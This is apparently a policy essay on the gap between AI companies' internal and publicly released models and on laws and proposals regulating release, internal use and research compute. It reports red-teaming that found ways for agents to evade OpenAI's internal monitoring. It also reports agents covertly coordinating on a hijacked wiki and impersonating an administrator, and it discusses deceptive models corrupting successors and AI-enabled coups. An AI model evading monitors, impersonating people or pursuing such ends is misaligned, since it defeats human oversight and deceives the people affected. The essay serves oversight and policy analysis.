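There is evidence that monitoring a company's own agents is hard. Researchers from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI used to monitor its internal agents up to July 21, 2026. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) reports several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. When the testing began, the system did not cover reinforcement learning runs. OpenAI was selling models to the public throughout this period, so safeguards it considered good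 enough for customers did not guarantee good internal monitoring. OpenAI says it has since fixed the gaps that affected its working systems, though METR has not verified this.

Companies should therefore have to say why they are withholding a model. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview mainly because outsiders could misuse its hacking skills, which is little evidence about the model's own aims. Anthropic also admitted that it was uncertain about the early versions, and that is a better reason to keep a model away from AI research. Patel's argument applies fully when a company withholds a model because of the model's own behaviour.

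AdamYedidia, whom Patel otherwise largely convinced, doubts that a trouble-free period on public sale is much evidence that a model is fit for AI research. Customers seldom give a model the chance to corrupt a successor, and a deceptive model might wait until it had that chance. Patel suggests that released models might refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals can't use them to catch up. That would stop most outsiders from testing the behaviour that matters most to his argument, because they would need special access to an unrestricted version.

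### Concentrated power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power. First, AI systems loyal to one leader could replace the soldiers and officials whom a coup usually needs and who can refuse to take part. Second, someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that other people later rely on. Third, a few people could have exclusive access to powerful AI abilities, such as planning and hacking.

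When a company's internal models are much more capable than its public ones, almost no one outside the company has access to those capabilities. METR thinks society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI, and releasing the model would reduce their advantage. A government department could use it to look for attacks on its own computers, and journalists could find out what someone could do by abusing it.

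Releasing the model wouldn't remove the company's advantage, though. Employees can still use a version without safeguards, and they have far more computing power than subscribers. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares a 36-hour research run inside a company with a fully used $200-a-month subscription over the same period. The run uses about 31 million tokens (the pieces of text that models process), while the subscriber gets about 3 million. The gap is much larger for a company that runs thousands of agents at once.

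Release also does little to stop a leader from using AI to replace people who might refuse orders, because the leader can do this with a public model too. Outsiders could test a released model for secret loyalties, but the company might have left those loyalties out of the public version. Internal controls would address these dangers more directly. For example, the company could require several people to approve sensitive uses and keep records that no single executive can erase. The risk of concentrated power is therefore a reason to keep the gap between internal and public models small, but it is a stronger reason to oversee internal use.

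### Learning about hidden models without releasing them

METR's published assessment of Anthropic lends some support to the fear that outsiders will underestimate AI. Mowshowitz says METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. If specialists got this wrong, legislators who judge AI by trying a public chatbot are unlikely to do better.

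But METR corrected the mistake through inspection, without a model release. Ordinary news outlets reported the result the same day, including Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Inspection can also reveal things that public use would not, such as how research staff use a model and whether more computing power explains the faster progress. Cotra used METR's report to argue that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company had said it "may imminently meet".

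METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample and question framing. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

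These reviews depend on the company's permission, and METR acknowledges that it might lose access in future if it criticises Anthropic's redactions. One member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR was open about this, but the case shows how few people have the expertise to inspect these companies and how closely those people are connected to the companies.

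METR (2025) planned to make such assessments regular, reviewing each company as a whole and combining the results into public reports on the industry. The assessments would then depend less on any single model launch, though they would work better if companies couldn't refuse to take part. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic's information, which would at least let elected officials see what the public can't.

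Voluntary incident reports are less reliable. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board to work together on tasks. In May, some impersonated an administrator by replacing one letter of the person's name with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. The case became public only in September, though OpenAI had apparently known about it for many months. A duty to report such incidents within days would help outsiders more than a model released whenever the company chooses, because they would learn of failures that may never occur in ordinary use.

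A limited release gives some outsiders direct experience with a model. It could be better for safety research than a public release, since a company can let a few researchers test a version that doesn't refuse requests. *Beware delaying public deployment* acknowledges that giving access to safety researchers, policymakers and businesses would have some benefits, but argues that a full release is valuable for understanding what models can do and for raising broad awareness.

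METR gives the example of a company with an image generator that can make convincing photographs of anything. If people know it exists, they can be suspicious of images they see online, and if they don't, someone with access can fool them. An announcement would give people much of this protection, but many won't take the danger seriously until they have made such a picture themselves. Researchers and regulators could probably get most of what they need from compulsory inspections and special access, but voters probably couldn't.

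### What an early release could cost

The author says the biggest downside of public release is plausibly that it helps rivals, which brings dangerous AI closer and shrinks the leader's advantage. The author still thinks the benefits are greater, though without much confidence. A company can limit this help by blocking the public version from doing AI research, but outsiders then learn less about how the model behaves as a researcher. Brinton, by contrast, argues that the release lag itself intensifies the race between companies.

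Release also gives a misaligned model more opportunities to do harm. Millions of people may connect it to their email, files and company software, and many of them will watch it less carefully than its developer does. The author admits that a model would need less capability to take over in these conditions, but would still prefer that companies try models in lower-stakes settings before letting them do AI research. The author adds that a model that would pose an unacceptable risk in either setting may be too dangerous to train. This order makes sense if the model's worst likely behaviour is a recoverable mistake, but much less sense if the company suspects that the model is deceptive, because more users would give it more chances to do harm.

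Delaying release might also be a first step towards delaying internal use, even if it does some harm by itself. The author thinks this is very possible and asks supporters who have this plan to admit it, at least to themselves. By November 2026, Amodei had proposed a waiting period before a company uses a new model to help build the next one, and annawang had proposed a period of safety testing before any other internal use. Attention had moved from release to research within half a year, although the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence of faster progress may have contributed more to this shift than any delayed release did.

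A release rule can serve as a first step if it puts independent evaluators inside companies to test models during training, because legislators can later extend those tests to internal use. A simple ban on sales gives legislators nothing to extend, and it might even persuade them that they have already dealt with the danger.

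## Laws and bills that act at the point of release

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that makes AI companies assess the worst dangers of their models. None sets a waiting period before release, and each has some provisions on internal use. In 2026 the US federal government held back models from two companies without any new statute, and members of Congress have since proposed a legal power to block dangerous models.

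How much each rule widens the internal-public gap depends on which event triggers it and on what the company may do before then.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act classifies a model as posing "systemic risk" by default if training it took more than 10^25 operations. To offer such a model in the EU, the developer has to notify the authorities, evaluate the model, reduce its risks and meet cybersecurity requirements. These duties took effect in August 2025.

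Whether they also apply to internal use depends on the distinction between models and systems. A system is a model together with the software and permissions that let it do things. The Act applies to a general-purpose model when a company places it on the EU market. It applies to a system earlier, when a company puts the system into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that keeps a new model to itself therefore seems to have no obligations under the Act, because it hasn't placed the model on the market.

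Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, argues that the Act probably does cover models used only inside a company, though he calls the question open. To get much use out of a model, a company has to connect it to code, computers and tools, which turns it into a system. Letting staff use that system puts it into service. Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, then treats the model inside the system as placed on the market. Kwon and Casper follow the same reasoning and conclude that the Act would cover most models in regular internal use.

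A company has two fairly good replies. The same recital exempts a model used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights. Building the next commercial model looks essential to selling it, but a company could dispute that. The definition also refers to own use "in the Union", so a company whose staff use the model only in California could say that the Act doesn't apply. Pistillo considers whether the Act could apply instead through a provision on systems whose output people use in the EU, but calling a new model the output of the model that helped to build it would be a stretch.

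The research exemptions in the European Union's AI Act are narrower than they look. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Pistillo, Kwon and Casper think this covers models built for safety experiments, for example, but not a general model that speeds up commercial development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service, and Recital 25 confirms that this includes research aimed at products, so the Act largely doesn't apply to training. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exemption more loosely, as covering research and development "before an AI system or model is released on the market". A company could cite that sentence to defend internal use as well.

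A code of practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. Signatories promise to assess systemic risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and to continue developing, selling or using the model only if they find its risks acceptable. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. The code could therefore require a company to stop developing a model, but each company sets its own risk levels and decides what is acceptable.

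The code's most informative document is the Model Report, which includes evaluation results, but a company has to give it to regulators only when it places the model on the market. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop other models, and outline its plans for further development over the next six months. Until the company submits the report, Kwon and Casper explain, regulators mainly see its general safety framework and any reports of serious incidents. They may see nothing more if the company never sells the model.

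The Act probably widens the gap only a little, because a company can do most of the required testing while it prepares a release. The gap could widen more for Europeans if companies release models elsewhere first and meet the EU's requirements afterwards.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so it does not cover a company that reaches the same capabilities with less computing power. Its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

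California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. The report doesn't need state approval, and a system card is enough if it contains the required information. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists SB 53 among rules that have delayed or could delay releases. That concern seems weak for SB 53, since a company can publish the report on the day of release and the largest developers were already writing similar documents.

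The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A bank that uses a model to repair its own software is not evaluating the model, so a limited release like Project Glasswing would seem to trigger the report. The public could then read about the model's dangers before being able to use it.

The duties for internal use are lighter. A large developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments removed these internal assessments from the public disclosure rules and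 made the summaries confidential.

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for 42 days before the first partners got it. A quarterly schedule could miss a period that short entirely. Under the law, companies should also review their risk assessments before they use a model "extensively internally", but the law doesn't define "extensively". Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements the law to affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, so a clear definition could matter well beyond the state.

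Companies must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, including those from internal use, but the definition is narrow. Most categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe (defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so the duty to report it would depend on whether the agents' behaviour met that test.

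### New York's RAISE Act

New York amended its AI safety law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Enforcement starts in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses California's definition of "deploy" and requires the same report at release and the same confidential summaries on internal use. Developers must submit the summaries every three months unless the state agrees to another schedule, and they must report a critical incident within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

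The Act also bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement. This duty begins at development, earlier than any duty in SB 53. But the company has to list only its identity, addresses, main owners and contact people, so officials learn which companies to question but not which models those companies have.

Neither state's law lets officials stop a release because a model is dangerous, so neither should widen the gap much. The laws also do little to narrow it, because the public learns about an internal model only once a third party gets access.

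### What the federal government did in 2026

An executive order in June called for a "voluntary framework" giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). If a company gives officials access while it finishes its own preparations, the review adds no delay. If the company is otherwise ready and waits the full 30 days, the gap grows by about 1.2 index points at the usual pace of progress, or 2.2 at the pace METR found at Anthropic. The review doesn't stop staff from using the model in the meantime.

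In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei compared advanced models to aircraft and proposed that the government block or reverse a release if a model failed safety tests. Axios reported on June 10, 2026, that he wanted the testing to be mandatory (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*). According to Quartz (2026), Anthropic's framework would cover models above 10^25 operations from companies with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending.

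The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the Anthropic framework that accompanied the essay, the government's power to block a model applies to deployment. If "deployment" means release, a company could keep using a model for AI research even after it failed the test for automated AI research, so the block would come too late to address that risk.

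On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, including Fable 5, which had been on sale for three days. Anthropic restored both models on July 1. *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that the controls may also have delayed internal use, though not development. One possible reason is that US export rules can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign employee as an export.

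Brinton's seven-month average gap for Anthropic rises by about 0.4 points when he counts the withdrawal. The withdrawal lasted only 19 days, so the public must have been roughly four or five points further behind during that time. Of the federal actions in 2026, this one most clearly widened the gap.

OpenAI then limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *Beware delaying public deployment* lists this as a restriction on public deployment only and does not suggest that it affected internal use.

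The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. The order's text supports the opposing view, since the framework is voluntary and no statute requires a company to apply for anything. Still, a company that had just seen Anthropic lose two products would find it hard to refuse a request, so Lawfare's description seems fair for the events of that summer. How the system has worked since then is less clear. In early November, The Information reported that officials would not disclose details (*Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

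An informal system may widen the gap between developed and released models more than a formal licence would. A licensing law can set a published standard and a deadline, which limits how long a finished model waits. A company that depends on officials' goodwill has no such standard or deadline, and it may respond by offering fewer models for release.

### Three bills in Congress

Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) reports that federal AI legislation has largely stalled, but this could change when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

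An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to hand over code, training data and model weights on request so that the Department of Energy could test for dangers such as scheming and loss of control. A developer that refused could not deploy its model. But the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody, so a company could run a very capable model internally for years without facing that penalty, as Kwon and Casper point out. Officials would also have to know about the company's work before they could ask for anything.

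Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Companies would have few requirements to meet before a release, so the bill might hardly slow routine releases. Its effect would depend on when the regulator chose to intervene.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the clearest selective slowdown of the three, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. If approval took six months and development continued, the public would fall about seven points further behind at the usual pace of progress, or 13 points at Anthropic's pace. A short deadline for decisions would prevent most of that increase.

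Of these laws and bills, the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would intervene most inside companies. It would place government evaluators there and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. By slowing development as well as release, it could protect the public without widening the gap between the two. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, though. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in mid-2028, but OpenAI hopes to have "a true automated AI researcher" by March of that year.

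### Whether liability delays the wrong stage

Liability for harm has no fixed trigger, but *Beware delaying public deployment* suggests it would probably act mostly at release. Suppose that each month, one user in a million suffers harm worth $1 million. A company with 100 million users would owe about $100 million a month. With only 5,000 users, all employees, its expected cost would be $5,000 a month. If an extra month of safety work halved the risk, it would save the company $50 million for every month the model was on sale and $2,500 for every month of internal use. The company would therefore have a strong reason to delay the sale but almost none to delay internal use.

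However, this calculation leaves out harm to people who don't use the model. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during an internal test. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. If the state wins, companies will have to count the risk from every agent they run, and one company can run thousands. The SAFE AI Act would similarly make developers liable under federal law for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

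The suit answers only part of the objection. Hugging Face could detect an intrusion and identify where it came from. But when a model passes a flaw to its successor, no one has been harmed yet, and once someone is, it may be impossible to trace the harm back through several generations of models. A company also can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company owns. Liability can therefore make companies isolate their hacking tests properly, but it gives them much less reason to be careful with automated AI research.

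### The case for acting at release

Release is easy to observe, since a company can hardly sell a model in secret. Internal use is hidden and may have no clear starting date, because staff can move gradually from trying a model out to depending on it. A law that applies to internal use may therefore be hard to enforce.

Regulators also know how to check products before sale. Amodei chose aviation as his model partly because he worries that rules written before a danger is clear will create paperwork and miss the real risks. Most criminals who would misuse a model first get access at release, and the partners who fixed software before Fable 5 went on sale benefited from the delay.

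A release gate can also affect development. If a company knows that its model must pass a safety test before sale, it has a reason to train for safety from the start, since fixing a finished model may mean months of lost revenue. This incentive doesn't apply to a model that the company means to keep for research, and it weakens as companies depend less on customers.

The comparison with ordinary products supports earlier oversight more than its defenders usually admit. Kwon and Casper note that drug companies have to give regulators their trial protocols before and during testing, and that nuclear plants have government inspectors on site. An aircraft awaiting approval also doesn't help design the next one. Amodei accepted in June that stricter measures might become necessary. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he was asking for evaluators inside companies and limits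 on the speed of AI research, as well as the risk assessments he had long supported for commercial models.

### The case for covering internal use

The incidents of summer 2026 changed the legal debate. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) cite the attack on Hugging Face and others on government websites in Australia and the United States, all by unreleased models. They want policymakers to oversee the creation of scientific protocols for AI research. In the Brennan Center for Justice brief *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover "risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors" as well as public releases.

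These incidents are strong evidence for rules on how companies run dangerous tests. Such rules could accompany a release gate without changing when the gate applies.

In a January 2026 study, Kwon and Casper identify a problem that would remain even if every law clearly covered internal use. Suppose a company assesses a model in January, then trains it further every day in February and connects it to new tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even though no single change was large enough to require a new assessment under the company's own criteria. The EU's code handles this better than the state laws because it lists extra tools and computing power as reasons to update a Model Report. But the company still decides whether a change is material, and neither state has an independent way to check the summaries it receives.

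Lawmakers could fix much of this by moving existing duties earlier. The EU could require the Model Report when serious internal use begins, and California could define "extensive" use and have someone verify the summaries. Officials would then learn about internal models sooner, and neither change would delay a release.

The table compares the rules and proposals by stage.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Training | Internal use | Release |
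|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Placing a model on the EU market or putting a system into service | Largely exempt, but the code's signatories assess risks throughout | Disputed | Evaluation, risk reduction and a detailed report |
| SB 53 (California) | Third-party access, plus a regular schedule for internal use | No approval needed | Confidential risk summaries | Public report, no approval needed |
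| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California, plus a filing before development in the state | Company must identify itself | Confidential risk summaries | Public report, no approval needed |
| Risk Evaluation Act (2025 federal bill) | Official request or release | Materials on request | Materials on request, but no penalty without a release | Ban for developers that refuse to take part |
| June 2026 executive order | Planned release | No limit | No limit | Voluntary government access up to 30 days before |
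| June 2026 export controls | Government order | Not delayed | Possibly delayed | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 request | Government request | No known limit | No known limit | Limited at first |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Regulator judges a model dangerous | No binding safety standards | No binding safety standards | Government could block dangerous models |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | Planned release | No approval needed | No approval needed | Approval required |
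| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Evaluators' findings or harm to others | Possible limits on capability growth | Evaluators inside companies, liability | Government could block dangerous models |
| Liability | Harm that someone can prove | Only if outsiders suffer harm | Only if outsiders suffer harm | Harm to users and others |

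## Proposals to slow internal use before or along with release

A company can obey the state laws in California and New York and still use an unreleased model to build its successor. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would restrict this. Some would make the company wait before using a new model for AI research, some would make it release the model first, and others would limit the computing power available for that research. Supporters estimate that the proposals would provide between a few weeks and about a year of extra time.

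### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei wants a federal law to include a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A company that finished a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait substantially. The company could still test the model, sell it or use it for other work.

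AI companies have used models in their research for years in harmless ways, such as writing code that filters training data. A model might one day build its successor without any human understanding the process. Amodei thinks no company should allow that, and wants a limit somewhere between the two. A waiting period sets the limit by date, so regulators don't have to rank research tasks by danger, but they must still decide what counts as capability research and when a model is "significantly" better.

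A company could exploit the second of those definitions. Suppose the threshold is five index points and each month the company finishes a model two points better than the last. If regulators compare each model only with its predecessor, none ever has to wait. annawang avoids this by comparing each new version with the last model that completed its wait, so the third version, six points ahead, would trigger the rule. The company would also file a short fingerprint of the model's weights with an auditor, which would start the waiting period and stop the company from later swapping in a different model. annawang would begin with a 10-day wait and possibly raise it to 90 days.

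### Anthropic's voluntary steps

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on future models' capabilities. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has also paused general release of new frontier models until it improves its filters against misuse, and may extend its six-week pretraining delay if necessary.

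Each month of the release pause leaves the public about 1.2 index points further behind if models improve at the usual 14 points a year, or 2.2 points at the pace METR measured at Anthropic. The 14-day wait and the pretraining delay slow work on Anthropic's next models, which limits how fast the gap can grow but doesn't give the public anything sooner. A release pause with no fixed end could easily outweigh both. Anthropic has a reasonable motive for the pause, since weak filters would let criminals use the models, but it is still a selective slowdown.

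### How much time a wait would buy

Lifland estimated the effects using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if maintained throughout, would delay the same milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. The pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

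All of these are medians of wide distributions. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland calls that generous, since Amodei's rule covers only significantly better models.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same AI Futures Project model to estimate delays to superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, about a third of a year, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37 days. Because they used the same model, their agreement with Lifland is not independent evidence that the model is right. They compare their result with Amodei's earlier hope that pacing might give "an extra year or two".

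Waiting slows research so little because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. How much worse depends on the speed of progress. Suppose AI multiplies the speed of research and this multiplier doubles every six months. A company limited to models two months old would work at 2^(−2/6), or about 79%, of the speed it could reach with its newest model. The table gives the loss of research speed for other cases. It leaves out progress from larger training runs, so the overall slowdown would be smaller.

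| Wait before research use | Multiplier doubles every 12 months | Every 6 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 3% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 months | 11% | 21% | 50% |
| 3 months | 16% | 29% | 65% |
| 9 months | 41% | 65% | 96% |

In August, the AI Futures Project suggested letting companies use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. Such a wait slows research most when AI is improving fastest. The project considers this an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself should expect the rule to slow research only slightly. The wait would also postpone the point at which a model could sabotage research or pass its own goals to its successor.

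The pretraining delay, by contrast, holds back one training run while research continues, and later runs may not be late. During the delay, staff can improve existing models with further post-training and use the idle chips for experiments, then start the January run with better methods. If the compute needed for a given performance halves every eight months, as in the estimate Carlsmith cites, six weeks of progress reduces the compute the run needs by about 11%.

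Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He measures the delay against Anthropic's competitors, while Lifland measures it against the arrival of dangerous AI, so they don't really contradict each other. If the extra security work prevents a theft, the delay will also have been worth much more than two or three days. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway.

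Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes that Anthropic is six model generations away from losing the ability to stop its AI. Even if each wait halted all progress, the total delay would be only 84 days (6 × 14). He also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do, because he thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what others do.

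Häggström is right about the length of the wait. His figure of 84 days favors Anthropic, since Gould and Bostock's simulation gives less than half that. The wait makes more sense as a trial. Lifland thinks it is useful practice, and it could show whether a company can separate capability research from its other work before a law requires that separation.

### Releasing a model before using it for research

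Patel supports Amodei's waiting period but would require the company to release the model during it. No company could use a model to build its successor until the model had been publicly available for at least 90 days. Brinton had proposed a simpler rule eight days earlier, under which a company could use only publicly released models for its internal research.

Both rules reverse the order in which Anthropic used Mythos. The AI Futures Project expects its nine-month rule to do the same, which it calls a "negative internal-public gap" because the public gets a model before the company's AI researchers can use it. A company could still keep a better model for testing, so some gap would remain, but the company couldn't use that model to widen it.

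The table applies each rule to Mythos, counting from February 24, when Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview. It treats Fable 5 as the public version and keeps its June 9 release date.

| Rule | First permitted research use | Compared with public release |
|---|---|---|
| None | February 24 | 105 days before |
| 14-day wait | March 10 | 91 days before |
| 60-day wait | April 25 | 45 days before |
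| 90-day wait | May 25 | 15 days before |
| Brinton's rule | June 9 | Same day |
| Patel's rule | September 7 | 90 days after |
| Nine-month rule | November 24 | 168 days after |

Even Amodei's longest initial wait would have ended before customers got the model. Patel's rule would have kept Mythos out of AI research for more than six months. If only days on sale counted, the date would have moved back to September 26, because the US government had Fable 5 taken off sale for 19 days.

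The true dates would probably have been later, because Anthropic would have had to build Fable 5 without help from Mythos Preview. Anthropic never sold Mythos Preview itself to the public, so a law requiring release of the same model would have prevented Anthropic from ever using it for research. In Patel's example, Fable counts as the public version of Mythos. That seems sensible, since a stricter test would rule out any release with added safeguards. But regulators would then have to decide how much a company may weaken the public version.

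#### Whether companies would rush their releases

Under either rule, the company loses a day of research with its best model for each extra day of safety work before release. That would have been a large loss for Anthropic in spring 2026, because its staff relied heavily on Mythos Preview. Yet a release in April, before adequate safeguards existed, would also have helped criminals.

Patel says companies should take time to build filters and monitors rather than release every model as soon as they finish training it. His rule doesn't force a release, because a company can keep doing research with an older model. But the rule does give companies a new reason to hurry, and it relies on them to resist that pressure.

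An independent safety test before release would largely solve this problem. Building good safeguards would then be the quickest way for a company to start using a model for research, so it would have a strong reason to put its best engineers on them. Amodei's proposed law would let the government block any release or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, so Patel's amendment would fit into it fairly well. A release-first rule adopted on its own could do real damage if the next model were as good at hacking as Mythos.

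A company might also release a model in name only, at a very high price or with very low usage limits. The law would have to define a public release by something harder to fake, such as the number of customers who use the model.

#### Whether a restricted release is enough

Patel would allow released models to refuse frontier AI research. He hopes his rule will alert the public and governments, help companies correct alignment problems, prevent a concentration of power and weaken the race between companies. Releasing a model that refuses such tasks serves only some of these aims.

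The public would still learn a lot from seeing what the model does in programming, law or medicine. Refusals would also reduce what competitors gain from each release. But power would remain concentrated, since only the company could use the skill that produces stronger models. Users would also find fewer alignment problems, because they couldn't watch the model do the work that matters most. Letting independent researchers use an unrestricted version during the same 90 days would help find more of them.

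Brinton's aims are more modest, so a restricted release suits them better. Brinton wants the public to be able to see an intelligence explosion if one happens, and thinks the current lag needlessly intensifies the race. Brinton doesn't expect the rule to slow AI enough by itself, but argues that it is clear and would do little harm to companies' revenue.

### Caps on research compute

A government could instead limit the share of a company's chips used to make its models more capable. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies log and classify every job run on their chips and publish the totals, which an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research and 19% to serve customers. Under a cap, it would move chips from capability research to serving customers and safety work. Larsen and Dean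 estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. They don't think a year is enough to prevent an AI takeover and would use it to set up something more lasting.

A rough check gives a similar answer. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% leaves the company with 4.3 times less research compute. If its total compute grows fourfold a year, research compute returns to its old level after about 12 to 13 months. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, such a cut delays progress by about that long but doesn't permanently slow it. The close match may be partly luck, because the model excludes acceleration driven by software alone and the 64% is only an example.

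A cap is nearly the opposite of a selective slowdown, because it holds back development while leaving more chips for customers. Under the AI Futures Project's estimate of how research speed depends on compute, 4.3 times less compute would make progress about three times slower. A three-month release lag would then leave the public about 1.1 index points behind, compared with 3.5 at the usual pace of 14 points a year. But a cap doesn't make a company release its best model, so the company could use all the extra chips to run older models for customers and keep the newest one for research.

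The AI Futures Project's August proposal instead sets minimum shares of compute, perhaps 70% for serving customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would also publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so a company that disguised capability research as safety work would be helping its competitors. But companies might keep their production methods out of the safety experiments, making those experiments less useful. In the most extreme version, a company would use all its compute for customers, which would stop the training of new frontier models without taking existing ones off the market.

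felipecalerof would combine a hard cap on total research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches it, and add a limit on individual training runs to make evasion harder. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as misalignment, while the tax is for harms that grow more gradually.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, challenges the assumption that safety research should take its compute from capability research. In Gan's economic model, a regulator limits both what customers lose and how long any capability can be delayed. Moving compute from customers to safety research early reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial risk is lower. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers the probability by less than one additional percentage point.

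This is an argument for a selective slowdown, since customers get less while capabilities arrive on schedule. It depends on how much safety research reduces risk and on the assumed limit on delay, which prevents the regulator from adding several years. The calculation includes catastrophe risk and services to customers but omits what the public learns by using new models. Still, it suggests that how a company uses the freed chips can matter as much as where they come from.

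### Combining a cap with a wait

A cap on AI R&D compute slows research immediately, but most of the delay it produces comes while models are still fairly weak. A required wait before deployment has little effect at first and more once AI does most of the research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge caps to be about as good as waits or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

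SB 27, a California bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 8, 2026, would slow AI developers' internal use of their models, with limits starting on April 1, 2027. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analyzing SB 27* that the bill would cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research. A developer would also have to wait for a set period after last changing a model's weights before using the model for that research. Customers could use the model during the wait, so the bill would not widen the gap between what developers and the public can use. The bill doesn't yet specify the cap or the length of the wait.

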